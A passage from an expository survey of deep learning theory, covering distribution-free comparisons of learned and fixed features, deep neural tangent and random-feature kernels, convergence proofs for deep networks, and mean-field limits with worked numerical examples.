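The network in this theorem is the best fit under a limit on the sum of squared weights, not the result of gradient descent. A separate theorem covers gradient flow on unlimited data, starting from very small weights, with a cubic g and noisier clusters. Early in training, each neuron aligns with the mean and the relevant direction of a single cluster. About K ln(K/δ) neurons are enough to cover all the clusters with probability 1 − δ, which is about 426 for K = 50 and δ = 0.01. The theorem does not show that training reaches a low test error,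 so the two results together do not prove that gradient descent beats the adaptive kernel.

In experiments with 40 input dimensions and 4,096 neurons, the Recursive Feature Machine matched the network when the data had one or two clusters and fell behind with 10 or 50. Abedsoltan and colleagues then grouped the inputs according to which neurons of a trained network contributed to the output, and fitted a separate Recursive Feature Machine in each group. These machines performed nearly as well as machines given the true clusters.

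## Comparisons that hold for every input distribution

The proofs that learned features beat fixed ones all assume a particular input distribution, usually Gaussian inputs or uniformly random bits, and the choice can matter a great deal. When the bits are uniform, the parity y = x₁x₂x₃ gives gradient descent no early information about which bits matter, because the average of y x_k is zero for every bit. If each bit is instead +1 with probability 75%, that average is 0.25 for the three relevant bits and 0.0625 for the others. Karchmer and Malach (2025), in *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent*, cite this kind of bias as a case where parities become much easier to learn.

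A distribution-free learner must reach a small error under every input distribution, without knowing the distribution in advance. Until 2026 nobody had proved that networks keep their advantage over fixed features under this requirement.

### Counting the fixed features a class needs

The results here concern classification with labels +1 and −1, where a linear predictor outputs the sign of a weighted sum of features. The dimension complexity of a class of functions is the smallest number of fixed features with which such predictors can match every function in the class on every input, and therefore under every input distribution.

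For the parities of d bits, 2^d features are enough, one for each parity, and the minimum number is also exponential in d. Gaussian elimination can still learn parities quickly, because finding the relevant bits amounts to solving linear equations modulo 2. A large dimension complexity therefore doesn't imply that a class is hard to learn in general, and the interesting comparison is with gradient descent on ordinary networks.

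Kamath and colleagues argued that the exact definition is too strict, since a learner may make a few errors and draw its features at random. They proposed a probabilistic version, which Karchmer and Malach later relaxed further by putting a prior (a probability distribution) on the functions in the class.

| Version | Feature map | Functions it must serve | Errors allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | one fixed map | all | none |
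| Probabilistic | random, chosen before the function and the input distribution | all | a share ε of inputs, on average |
| Average | random, may depend on the prior | all but a share δ under the prior | a share ε of inputs, on average |

Exact dimension complexity can be exponentially larger than the probabilistic version. Kamath and colleagues give a class of functions on d bits whose probabilistic dimension complexity is at most of order d⁴/ε, while the exact one is at least 2^(c·d^(1/4)) for some constant c > 0.

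The same dimension-counting argument shows that, for parities, the probabilistic version remains exponential under squared error. Kamath and colleagues had no comparable bound for the fraction of misclassified inputs because of the circuit-complexity obstacle.

### What distribution-free gradient descent implies

Karchmer and Malach prove a result that favours fixed features. They consider mini-batch gradient descent that runs for T steps on a model with p weights, clips each gradient entry to between −1 and 1, and rounds it to precision c. The model can be a network of any depth. If this method learns every function in a class under every input distribution, then for any prior on the class, a number of random features polynomial in Tp/c² is enough to approximate most of the functions, in the sense of the average version above.

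The proof first translates gradient descent into statistical queries. The answer to a statistical query can be any value within a tolerance τ of the average of some bounded function of the input and the label. Each entry of a batch gradient is roughly such an average, so the whole run amounts to Tp queries with tolerance c/8.

The statistical query dimension q is the largest number of functions in the class whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/q under some input distribution. An older theorem implies that q is at most of order Tp/c². For parities q = 2^d, so this bound alone implies that gradient descent of this kind needs Tp/c² to be exponential in d.

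A theorem by Sherstov then connects q to a game in which one player knows only the function, the other knows only the input, and they exchange two bits to guess the label. If the function and input are drawn independently, from any distributions, some strategy has a correlation of at least 1/(8q²) with the label. It follows that two functions f and g drawn from the prior have an average squared correlation of at least order 1/q⁸. A random g, or its negation, is therefore a feature that sometimes predicts f slightly better than chance.

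The last step is boosting, which combines many weak predictors into a good one by repeatedly giving more weight to the examples that the current combination gets wrong. It needs about q¹⁶ weak predictors, and finding each one takes about q⁸ draws, so the total is about q²⁴ features. With q = 10 that is 10²⁴ features, so the theorem does not offer a practical replacement for a network.

One step in this argument looks incomplete. The proof shows that, for each input distribution, most functions have useful features, but the theorem needs most functions to have useful features under every distribution at once, including the reweighted ones that boosting creates. For example, a class on 1,000 points might contain, for each point, the function that is −1 there and +1 everywhere else. If we draw 100 of these functions as features, any weighted sum of them has the same value at all 900 remaining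 points. If the target is −1 at one of those 900 points, and the distribution puts half its weight on that point and spreads the rest evenly over the others, the best weighted sum has an error of about 45%. The theorem still holds for this class because three other features represent it exactly. If the points are placed on a circle, a straight line can cut off any one of them. But the features drawn in the proof do not always work, so the general case seems to need a further argument.

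The theorem also covers only coarse gradients, because it needs a batch size of at least order ln(Tp)/c², where c is the gradient precision. If Tp is a billion and the unknown constant is 1, c = 0.01 requires a batch of more than 200,000 examples. Some such condition is unavoidable. Once c is below 1/(8 × batch size), gradient descent on specially built networks can simulate any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination for parities. For a batch of 100, that threshold is 0.00125, and 32-bit arithmetic is much more precise. Nobody expects standard networks to behave like these constructions, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

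### An open question and its answer for statistical queries

Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026), in *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?*, asked whether a class has exact dimension complexity at most a constant times TS if T steps of stochastic gradient descent on a fully connected ReLU network with S weights learn it with error below ¼ under every distribution. They asked the same about algorithms that make k statistical queries with tolerance τ, where the proposed bound is a constant times k/τ².

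*A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (Patel, September 2026) proves that a class can be efficiently learnable with statistical queries under every input distribution and still have no small feature map. The input has b³ bits, divided into b known blocks of b² bits each. Each function in the class is an OR of b conjunctions, one per block, and each conjunction uses only bits from its own block. For b = 2, one such function is "(bit 1 is on and bit 3 is off) or (bit 6 is on)". An earlier theorem by Razborov and Sherstov implies that any feature map that represents the whole class needs 2^Ω(b) features.

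Patel's learner relies on the fact that if the OR is true about half the time, at least one of the b conjunctions is true with probability at least 1/(3b). That conjunction is never true when the OR is false, so it predicts the OR correctly with probability at least ½ + 1/(5b), or 52% for b = 10. A recent algorithm for learning conjunctions from imperfect labels finds a rule nearly as good with 2^Õ(b^(2/3)) queries, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors, and boosting reduces the error to 1%. If b grows like (ln d)^(3/2), up to smaller factors, and the other input bits are irrelevant, the number of queries is polynomial in the input dimension d, while the number of fixed features is not.

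An AI system had also worked on the problem. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *VALG*, describe a system of AI agents that formulates and proves theorems in learning theory. It reported full answers to two of nine questions from the same conference, but neither of these concerned fixed features. On the questions of Feldman and colleagues, its theorems all try to show that distribution-free learning does imply few features, and they all need extra assumptions:

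- For two-layer ReLU networks without biases, the raw inputs are enough if every target satisfies h(−x) = −h(x) and the error is below 1/(2(d + 1)), or about 0.5% for d = 100. The proof uses the identity σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, which makes the odd part of the network linear.
- For networks of bounded depth without biases, polynomially many random features are enough if the start guarantees that no neuron switches on or off during training. This is close to assuming lazy training.
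- For statistical queries, the dimension complexity is at most polynomial in 1 + k/τ², a weaker bound than the proposed one, if the learner's possible outputs, averaged over its internal randomness, span a space whose dimension is polynomial in the same quantity.

Zhang and colleagues call all of these partial progress. For statistical queries, they say the missing step is a proof that the relevant outputs always span a space of dimension at most a constant times k/τ². Patel's theorem implies that no such proof exists.

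### A network that learns the class

Statistical-query algorithms can be quite unlike network training, so Patel's theorem left the question about networks open. Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, then showed that a two-layer ReLU network can learn the same class. Each neuron sees the bits of a single block, together with their negations, and has a bias. Training has two stages:

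1. The first layer takes one step on a batch of examples. Each weight moves by exactly 1 in the direction that lowers the loss, or stays put if its gradient is zero. When computing the gradient, the algorithm adds random noise to every neuron's bias, separately for each example.
2. The first layer is then frozen, and stochastic gradient descent trains the output weights on fresh examples. This is a convex problem.

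The output weights start at ±1/√m, which corresponds to the kernel scaling α = √m. An ordinary gradient step of order 1 would barely move the first layer. The size of a sign step does not depend on the size of the gradient, so the weights change by much more than their tiny starting values and the features change completely.

The noise determines what each neuron learns. Occasionally it switches a neuron on for only a few examples, all with label +1, and off for the rest of the batch. The step then adds 1 to the weight of every bit or negated bit that is active in at least one of those examples. Suppose the conjunction is "bit 1 is on and bit 3 is off" and the examples are 1100 and 1001. Every bit and negated bit is active in at least one of them except "bit 1 off" and "bit 3 on", so only these two weights stay near zero. Every input activates four of the eight bits and negations, so after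 the step the neuron's input is a constant minus the number of violated conditions, plus a small random term. It is lowest for inputs such as 0110, which violate both conditions.

In larger blocks, a few examples usually also leave some irrelevant bits uncovered, so the count is imperfect. The proof uses a cutoff r that the count rarely exceeds on inputs satisfying the conjunction. It then constructs a polynomial that equals 1 when no condition is violated and is close to 0 for 1 to r violations. The small random starting weights, which remain after the step, serve as random features for building this polynomial.

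The cutoff determines the cost. The chance that the noise selects the right examples makes the logarithm of the width grow like b²/r, while the polynomial makes it grow like √r, ignoring logarithms. These are equal at r = b^(4/3), where both are b^(2/3). The total run time for error ε is

exp(O(b^(2/3) ln²(b/ε))),

compared with the 2^Ω(b) features that exact linear representation needs. In terms of a time budget R, the network can learn some class within R steps for which the number of fixed features is at least R to the power of order (ln R)^(1/3).

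This gap is asymptotic, and because of the logarithms it appears only at very large b. If all the unknown constants are 1 and ε = 0.1, the run time is smaller than 2^b only when b exceeds about 330 million blocks, at which point the run time is a number with about 100 million digits.

Barzilai considers the question of Feldman and colleagues settled, and it is if "natural" gradient-based training is understood broadly. But the network is not fully connected, because the division into blocks is built into its wiring, and it is not trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. Barzilai leaves open whether stochastic gradient descent without added noise can achieve a similar separation.

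### Why the two results do not contradict each other

Karchmer and Malach conclude that random features can do most of what distribution-free gradient descent does, while Barzilai concludes that fixed features cannot match it. The conclusions differ because Barzilai's lower bound is for a single feature map that represents every function in the class without error, whereas Karchmer and Malach allow a few errors and a few exceptional functions.

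Both statements can hold for the same class. Karchmer and Malach's theorem does not cover Barzilai's training, partly because the second stage uses one example per step. But the theorem's bound on the number of random features depends only on q, and Patel's algorithm shows that q is at most 2^Õ(b^(2/3)) for the ORs of conjunctions. Raising this to the 24th power only multiplies the exponent by a constant, so if the theorem is right, 2^Õ(b^(2/3)) random features approximate most functions in the class, even though representing all of them exactly takes 2^Ω(b).

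The comparison in Barzilai's theorem is somewhat uneven, because the network may misclassify a share ε of the inputs, while the linear predictors must classify every input correctly. Kamath and colleagues had warned that a high exact dimension complexity does not rule out learning with random features.

The first training stage also hardly uses the labels. If every label in its batch were replaced with +1, the useful neurons would still appear and the rest of the proof would still work. The features adapt to the input distribution, and only the output layer has to learn the target. For any one distribution, a random feature map of size 2^Õ(b^(2/3)), built from unlabelled examples, can therefore approximate any function in the class with high probability.

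## Deep networks with fixed features

The random-feature and neural tangent kernel models extend to many layers with little new mathematics. Kernel regression needs only the similarities between inputs, and we can compute these one layer at a time for a deep network at random initialization.

Write L for the number of hidden layers, so that a two-layer network has L = 1. Let the inputs have length 1 and every hidden layer m neurons. Layer ℓ outputs

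h_ℓ(x) = √(2/m) σ(W_ℓ h_(ℓ−1)(x)), with h_0(x) = x,

where W_ℓ is a table of standard Gaussian starting weights, and the network computes f(x) = u·h_L(x). The factor of √2 suits ReLU, which discards half of a Gaussian's mean square. With it, h_ℓ(x) keeps a length of about 1 at every depth.

### The kernel, layer by layer

Let k_ℓ be the similarity h_ℓ(x)·h_ℓ(x′). A neuron in layer ℓ applies the same Gaussian weights to h_(ℓ−1)(x) and h_(ℓ−1)(x′), which gives two Gaussian numbers a and b with variance 1 and correlation k_(ℓ−1). With infinitely many neurons, k_ℓ is the average of 2σ(a)σ(b). For ReLU this is the two-layer formula again, applied to the previous layer's similarity instead of the raw inputs:

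k_ℓ = [(π − φ) k_(ℓ−1) + sin φ]/π, where φ is the angle with cosine k_(ℓ−1).

This is the kernel of a deep random-feature model, in which all the hidden layers stay frozen.

The tangent kernel K_ℓ also counts the hidden weights. The output weights contribute k_ℓ. Weights further down affect the output only through the neurons of layer ℓ, so their contribution is the previous tangent kernel multiplied by twice the probability that a random neuron is active on both inputs:

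K_ℓ = K_(ℓ−1) (π − φ)/π + k_ℓ, with K_0 = x·x′.

*Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* (Bietti and Bach, 2020) starts from this pair of recursions. For two inputs at right angles, k_0 = 0 and φ = 90°, so k_1 = 1/π ≈ 0.318, and K_1 has the same value because K_0 = 0. In the second layer the angle is 71.4°, which gives k_2 ≈ 0.494 and K_2 ≈ 0.318 × 0.603 + 0.494 ≈ 0.686. The values in the last column are divided by L + 1, the tangent kernel of an input with itself.

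| Hidden layers L | k_L | K_L | K_L/(L + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.318 | 0.318 | 0.159 |
| 2 | 0.494 | 0.686 | 0.229 |
| 3 | 0.605 | 1.060 | 0.265 |
| 7 | 0.809 | 2.490 | 0.311 |
| no limit | 1 | infinite | 0.250 |

Every layer makes different inputs look more alike. At great depth 1 − k_ℓ shrinks like 1/ℓ², the factor (π − φ)/π is about 1 − 3/ℓ, and K_ℓ grows like ℓ/4. The last column therefore tends to ¼ for any two different inputs. In this limit, kernel regression without a penalty fits the training labels exactly but predicts the same value, Σy_i/(n + 3), at every new input.

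*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) shows that this collapse can be avoided if depth and stopping time scale suitably with dataset size. This keeps deep kernels usable, but it is not evidence that they outperform shallow ones.

### Convergence proofs for many layers

Du, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, extended the two-layer convergence argument to deep networks with smooth activations. Here λ0 is the smallest eigenvalue of the part of the infinite-width tangent kernel that belongs to the last hidden layer's weights. The proof can ignore the other parts because they cannot lower the smallest eigenvalue. For a fully connected network, the main term in the required width is

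2^(O(L)) n⁴/λ0⁴.

The exponential factor arises because the first layer's kernel is slightly wrong at finite width, and each later layer can multiply that error by a constant. If the constant were 2, twenty layers would multiply the error by about a million. Du and colleagues say that the factor comes from their analysis and that fully connected networks may not need it. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, working at the same time, avoided it for ReLU networks, but their proof needs a width of order n³⁰L³⁰.

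A residual network adds each layer's output to its input. Du and colleagues scale the added part by 1/L, so each layer multiplies the error by at most 1 + c/L for a constant c, and all L layers together multiply it by at most e^c. The required width is then polynomial in depth, of order n⁴L² for n training examples, if the inputs are not too similar. For n = 1,000, that is still 10¹² neurons per layer, multiplied by L².

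Later proofs reduced the dependence on n:

- *Stronger Convergence Results for Deep Residual Networks* (2019) lowered the width of residual networks to linear in n.
- Nguyen and Mondelli (2020), in *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer*, needed only one wide layer, followed by layers that get narrower. It has about n² neurons for a standard random start.
- *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (2021) obtained linear width for deep ReLU networks.

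*Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (Bombari, Amani and Mondelli, 2022) gives the smallest width so far for fitting arbitrary labels. The result requires the number of weights between the last two hidden layers to exceed the number of examples n, up to logarithmic factors, so about √n neurons per layer are enough. No proof can reduce this width much, because a network generally needs about as many weights as examples to fit arbitrary labels.

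However, the logarithmic factor multiplying n is ln⁸n. For 50,000 examples it is about 190 million, and its square root raises the width from √n ≈ 224 to about three million neurons. In an experiment by Bombari and colleagues, networks with three hidden ReLU layers reached zero loss once the widths were of order √n, so the logarithmic factor is probably an artifact of the proof.

The theorem also requires the output weights to start with d³n² times their normal variance, and neurons to be paired so that their initial outputs cancel. For 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, the output weights are about 8.5 billion times larger than usual. Weights this large keep even a narrow network lazy, as a large output scale α does.

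Classification needs less width, as in the two-layer case. In *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) assume that the deep tangent features separate the classes with margin γ. The width they require is of order L¹⁶/γ⁸, with n only inside logarithms, and their bound on the test loss is of order L⁶/(γ²n). With three hidden layers and γ = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the width is about 4 × 10¹⁵ and the bound on the test loss falls below 1 only after about 73,000 examples. Extra layers make both bounds worse unless the margin grows with depth.

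*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) applies outside the lazy regime. It requires a single wide block near the output and allows learning rates that do not shrink with the width. But it guarantees only that training gets close to a stationary point, which may have a high loss.

### Why depth does not help these kernels

Depth can greatly reduce the number of neurons a trained network needs. The function g(x) = 2max(0, x) − 4max(0, x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Each further layer of two neurons can apply g again, which doubles the number of straight pieces. Ten hidden layers with 20 neurons in all can therefore produce a zigzag of 1,024 pieces, for which a two-layer network needs at least 1,023 neurons. *A Survey on Statistical Theory of Deep Learning* (Suh and Cheng, 2024) reviews many results of this kind,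 including one on compositions of simpler functions.

These constructions rely on carefully chosen weights in every layer. In a kernel model, random initialization fixes the intermediate features. Training only reweights them, so it cannot make the first layer's features more useful to the second.

Bietti and Bach made the resulting limit precise for fully connected ReLU networks, with inputs spread uniformly over the sphere. The kernel then depends only on the cosine c between two inputs, and its eigenvalues for functions of high degree depend on how it behaves near c = 1 and c = −1. Write c = 1 − t. For small t, one ReLU layer changes the similarity to about

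1 − t + 0.3 t^(3/2).

Applying the same step again gives 1 − t + 0.6 t^(3/2), and L layers give 1 − t + 0.3L t^(3/2). Depth changes the coefficient but not the power 3/2. Similarly, the tangent kernel has a t^(1/2) term at every depth.

Bietti and Bach prove that a power ν makes the degree-p eigenvalues decay like p^(−d−2ν+1). At any depth, the eigenvalues therefore decay like p^(−d−2) for random features and p^(−d) for the tangent kernel. Since the squared RKHS norm divides each component of a function by its eigenvalue, deep and shallow kernels can represent the same functions, with norms that differ by at most a constant factor. That factor depends on L and d, so the theorem does not conflict with the collapse at infinite depth. However, two-layer ReLU kernels miss some odd or even functions that deeper ones can fit. A small change to the shallow kernel, such as adding a bias to the tangent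 model, fixes this.

The tangent kernel even has the same eigenvalue decay as a kernel not derived from any network, the Laplace kernel exp(−c|x − x′|), where c is now a constant.

Tests on images are consistent with the theorem. With 50,000 handwritten digits, the random-feature kernel reached 98.60% accuracy with one hidden layer and 98.65% to 98.67% with two to four. The tangent kernel's accuracy stayed between 98.46% and 98.53%. At finite width, depth can even make predictions worse. On an artificial task with about √n neurons per layer, one random hidden layer predicted better than two.

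The theorem describes high degrees at a fixed input dimension. For low degrees in high dimensions, the polynomial staircase applies at any depth, because every fully connected kernel is computed from x·x′ and so depends only on the angle between the inputs when they lie on a sphere. Yehudai and Shamir's lower bound for a single ReLU neuron also covers features from deep random networks.

St-Arnaud and colleagues object that the tangent model's features are not entirely static. Each neuron barely moves, but the layer as a whole moves by a distance of order 1 even as m grows. However, the layer's unscaled activations have a total length of order √m, so the similarities between inputs change by a fraction of only about 1/√m.

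### Architectures that escape the theorem

With the step activation, which outputs 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise, L random layers give the power 1/2^L instead of ½. The kernel's eigenvalues therefore decay more slowly in deeper networks, and the kernel can represent rougher functions. However, the slope of a step is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot train the hidden layers.

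Convolutional networks are a more practical exception. Each neuron takes a small patch of the image as input, and the same weights are used at every position. In the convolutional recursion, k_ℓ becomes a table of similarities between each patch of one image and each patch of the other. Each further layer combines neighbouring entries, so deeper layers compare larger regions. If the network averages over positions before its output, the final kernel sums the entries for all pairs of positions, so shifting an object hardly changes the similarity.

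Suppose two images contain the same small bright spot in different places. Their pixel vectors are orthogonal, and a fully connected kernel treats them as unrelated. A convolutional kernel with averaging detects the matching patch. Depth can matter here because it controls the size of the regions compared, though Bietti and Bach explicitly leave open what it adds. The designer, not training, supplies the locality and the tolerance to shifts. Experiments are needed to determine how accurate these kernels are on real images.

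### A low loss without staying near the start

All the proofs above that deep networks reach zero loss keep the weights close to their starting values. Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026) drop this restriction in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*. They add Gaussian noise of strength 1/β to gradient flow, and weight decay matched to the noise so that without data the weights would keep their starting distribution. Individual weights can still move far from their starting values.

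The loss moves this distribution away from the starting one, but a version of the second law of thermodynamics bounds the relative entropy between the two, at all times, by β times the average starting loss. An event with probability q at the random start therefore has probability at most about q^(1/β) later in training, up to a constant factor. With β = 100, a starting probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ can grow to at most about e⁻¹⁰.

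The probability that the tangent kernel has a very small eigenvalue is about exp(−m/(n ln n)) at initialization, omitting constants, and therefore about exp(−m/(βn ln n)) during training. If the width m is well above βn, this probability stays negligible and the kernel remains well conditioned even though the weights have moved. The average loss then falls exponentially to a floor, at a rate that does not depend on the noise, unlike the rate guaranteed for mean-field Langevin dynamics.

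The noise keeps the loss floor above zero, at about n²/β for deep networks and n/β for two-layer ones under the standard scaling. Reaching a small fixed loss therefore takes a width of order n³ for deep networks and n² for two-layer ones, up to logarithms. For 1,000 examples and a target loss of 0.1, the bound for deep networks is 10¹⁰ neurons per layer before constants. Earlier proofs without noise require far fewer neurons.

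Tsipory and colleagues also explain why β must be at least of order n. With stronger noise, an existing bound implies that the gap between training and test loss vanishes as n grows. A low training loss on random labels would then imply a low test loss on random labels, which is impossible. For two-layer networks, they prove that, under further conditions, training reaches zero loss with high probability if the noise is switched off after a suitable time.

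This hardly counts as feature learning. In Tsipory and colleagues' experiments with a two-layer network, the tangent features turned substantially away from their starting directions, and a model linearised at the start did not fully describe the training. But noise and weight decay would replace the starting weights with fresh random ones even without data. The proof requires only that the weights stay typical of a random draw, and it holds for arbitrary bounded labels, so it gives no reason to think the new features suit the task better than the old ones. Tsipory and colleagues say that their analysis does not rule out lazy behaviour.

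The argument also fails under the mean-field scaling, where the features would have to adapt. The weight-decay part of the floor becomes about n²m²/β², so β must be at least of order nm. The width condition requires m to exceed βn, which is then at least of order n²m, so no width can satisfy it.

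## Deep networks whose features move

Every convergence proof for deep networks so far keeps the features close to a random draw. The mean-field model lets features move, but the 2021 comparison of the three models listed its extension to deep networks as open. A network with three layers of weights is enough to show why. Let it compute

h_k(x) = (1/m) Σ W_kj σ(θ_j·x), with j running from 1 to m,

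f(x) = (1/m) Σ u_k σ(h_k(x)), with k running from 1 to m.

The first hidden layer is the same as in a two-layer network. Neuron k of the second hidden layer combines the first layer's outputs with its own weights W_kj and applies σ again. Both sums carry the mean-field factor 1/m.

### Neurons with infinitely many weights

In a two-layer network, each neuron is described by d + 1 numbers at any width, so the distribution of neurons can approach a limit as the network gets wider. A neuron in the second hidden layer of a deeper network has m incoming weights, so the number of weights needed to describe it grows with the width. In the limit, these weights become a function that assigns a weight to every neuron in the first hidden layer, and those neurons also change during training.

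The neurons also can't be treated separately, because every neuron in the second hidden layer takes input from the same neurons in the first. Reordering the first hidden layer therefore changes the network unless the columns of W are reordered to match. *Mean Field Limit of the Learning Dynamics of Multilayer Neural Networks* (Nguyen, 2019) lists this shared input among the reasons why the two-layer derivation doesn't carry over. A single distribution of neurons no longer determines the output, since it leaves out which weight connects which pair.

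### Independent weights make neurons identical

If the W_kj start as independent draws with mean w̄, then by the law of large numbers h_k(x) approaches w̄ E[σ(θ·x)] as m grows, which is the same for every k. For example, if all weights are standard Gaussian (so w̄ = 0), σ is ReLU and x has length 1, the standard deviation of h_k is √(0.5/m). At m = 10,000 this is about 0.007, so all 10,000 neurons in the second hidden layer receive inputs close to zero.

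Training separates them only partly. The two averages shrink the gradient for W by a factor of m², so the learning rate has to make up for it. With a smooth σ, gradient flow then gives

dW_kj/dt = (2/n) Σ e_i u_k σ′(h_k(x_i)) σ(θ_j·x_i), with i running from 1 to n,

where e_i = y_i − f(x_i) is the training error. Neuron k enters the right-hand side only through u_k and h_k. In the limit all the h_k start equal, so two neurons with the same output weight receive the same changes and remain equal throughout training. If every output weight starts at +1 or −1, the second hidden layer acts like two neurons, however wide it is.

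With a third hidden layer, even this distinction disappears for the neurons in the middle. The training signal that reaches a middle neuron from above is an average over many independent weights, so all middle neurons receive the same signal. *A Rigorous Framework for the Mean Field Limit of Multilayer Neural Networks* (Nguyen and Pham, 2020) proves that all neurons in a middle layer compute the same function of the input at any fixed training time, if the weights start independent and the biases start equal. With four or more hidden layers, the weights between two middle layers all shift by the same amount, so training adjusts only one number for the whole matrix. Random starting biases keep the neurons different, but a middle neuron's behaviour still depends only on its own starting bias.

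### Convexity disappears

The two-layer loss is convex in the distribution of neurons because the network's output is linear in that distribution. With three layers, the average over the first hidden layer is inside the activation function σ, and the output weights multiply the result.

Mixing the parameter distributions of two networks with zero loss can produce a network with positive loss. In a ReLU network with one input x = 1, target 1 and every W_kj fixed at 1, the output for positive θ is the product of the means of θ and u. The network fits the target when every θ = 2 and every u = ½, and also when every θ = ½ and every u = 2. Mixing these two distributions half and half in each layer makes both means 1.25, so the output is 1.56 and the loss is 0.32.

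Fang, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Convex Formulation of Overparameterized Deep Neural Networks*, attribute a gap in the theory at that time to this loss of linearity. Nguyen had derived equations for how a deep mean-field network changes during training, but no result guaranteed that it would reach a low loss.

### Three attempts at a limit

Nguyen described each neuron by a conditional distribution, which gives its incoming weights for each possible neuron below. Only the mean of that distribution matters in the limit. The derivation was not rigorous, so he tested it on MNIST with four-layer networks of 100 to 1,600 neurons per hidden layer. The learning curves of the wider networks nearly coincided. This is evidence that a limit exists, although a network with collapsed middle layers would behave the same way.

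Araújo, Oliveira and Yukimura (2019), in *A mean-field limit for certain deep neural networks*, proved a limit for networks with at least three hidden layers by following whole paths of weights from the input to the output. Weights in the middle have a gradient of order 1/m², while the first and last weights have one of order 1/m, so the proof freezes the first and last layers to avoid the mismatch. It also requires bounded, smooth activations, which excludes ReLU. The collapse takes another form here, in that the weights along a path become independent of one another in the limit, except for the two next to the input and the two next to the output.

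Nguyen and Pham removed the frozen layers. They give each neuron a fixed label and treat the weights between two layers as a function of a pair of labels. Training changes these functions, and a finite network is built by sampling labels at random from each layer. The labels can be correlated with the weights in any way, so this description also covers starting weights that are not independent.

For a fixed training time, Nguyen and Pham's theorem gives a typical distance between the real weights and those of the limit of order m^(−c) + ε^c, up to logarithms, where m is the narrowest width and ε the step size. The constant c does not depend on depth or training time, but they only show that it is below ½. If c = 0.2, halving the m^(−c) term takes 32 times as many neurons. An earlier version of the paper had c = ½ for starting weights bounded in every layer after the first.

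### A global minimum without convexity

Nguyen and Pham also prove that a three-layer network with independent starting weights can reach a global minimum, a result that first appeared at a conference as *Global Convergence of Three-layer Neural Networks in the Mean Field Regime* (2021). The proof does not use convexity. Suppose training has stopped, so that dW_kj/dt is zero for every pair of neurons. Then for each output weight u,

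Σ e_i u σ′(h(x_i)) σ(θ·x_i) = 0

for every θ in the first hidden layer. If those θ cover the whole space, their neurons can together approximate any function, and the only quantity uncorrelated with all of them is zero. The slope σ′ is never zero for an activation such as tanh. All the errors e_i must therefore be zero, unless every output weight has vanished. When the output weights train, the proof rules this out by requiring a starting loss below that of always predicting zero.

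The assumption that θ covers the whole space when training stops is the weak point, since successful training often concentrates the neurons at a few points. Nguyen and Pham use a topological argument to prove that θ covers the space at any finite time, as in Chizat and Bach's two-layer proof. To get from finite times to the end of training, they assume that the weights converge and that the speed of W goes to zero uniformly over the neurons. They show that a slightly weaker form of this uniform slowdown is necessary for reaching the minimum, but nobody can check it before training. The theorem also needs a loss with a bounded slope, such as the Huber loss, which grows linearly for large errors.

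The result is compatible with collapse, because a single neuron in the second hidden layer can represent almost any function, since its input h(x) is a weighted average over all the neurons in the first hidden layer. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer three layers to two.

In deeper networks, the identical middle neurons become a bottleneck, so Nguyen and Pham replace the independent weights with correlated ones. They require the incoming and outgoing weights of a layer's neurons, seen as functions on the neighbouring layers, to together cover all possible functions. Independent weights fail this requirement because averaging them against any fixed feature of the layer below gives the same value for every neuron. Training preserves the coverage at all finite times, and networks of any depth then reach a global minimum under a similar convergence assumption. In a residual network,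 a skip connection from the first hidden layer to the last can have the same effect.

These convergence results hold only in the limit where first the step size goes to zero, then the widths and finally the training time go to infinity. They don't give the number of neurons or steps needed to reach a chosen loss, whereas Glasgow and Bruna's two-layer theorem does.

### Convexity by changing the population

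Fang, Gu and colleagues recover convexity by a change of variables they call neural feature repopulation, which *Over Parameterized Two-level Neural Networks Can Learn Near Optimal Feature Representations* (2019) introduced for two-layer networks. If a kind of neuron becomes k times as common and its outgoing weights are divided by k, the network's output doesn't change. Suppose half the neurons compute feature a with output weight 3 and half compute b with output weight 1, so the network outputs 1.5a + 0.5b. If 75% compute a and 25% compute b, both output weights become 2 and the output is the same, but the average squared output weight falls from 5 to 4.

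Applying this to every hidden layer turns any network into an equivalent one with fixed reference populations. The predictions are then linear in the transformed output weights, and the populations affect only the penalty, so whether the whole objective is convex depends on the penalty.

The penalty that works averages the absolute size of each neuron's outgoing weights, squares the result and averages the squares over the layer. In the new variables each term has the form A²/p, where p is the density of neurons in that layer and A is linear in the population above it. This form is jointly convex in A and p. Ordinary weight decay leads to terms of the form B/p, which are not jointly convex. Fang, Gu and colleagues motivate their penalty separately, as a way to reduce the error from sampling finitely many neurons.

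They state that parts of their analysis are not fully rigorous. Convexity also does not prove that ordinary training finds the minimum, because gradient descent still moves neurons continuously, as in the two-layer mean-field model.

### Scalings that keep the neurons different

Collapse comes from dividing a sum of independent terms by m. Yang and Hu's maximal update parametrisation divides by √m between hidden layers and keeps 1/m only at the output:

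h_k(x) = (1/√m) Σ W_kj σ(θ_j·x).

The random terms now add up to a Gaussian number of order 1 that differs for each neuron. With a learning rate of order m, each W_kj starts at about 1 and moves by about 1/√m. These small changes line up with the features, so their contributions add up, whereas those of the random starting weights partly cancel. For m = 10,000, each weight changes by about 0.01, and 10,000 aligned changes change h_k by 10,000 × 0.01/100 = 1. Under the NTK scaling, each weight moves by about 0.0001 and h_k changes by only 0.01.

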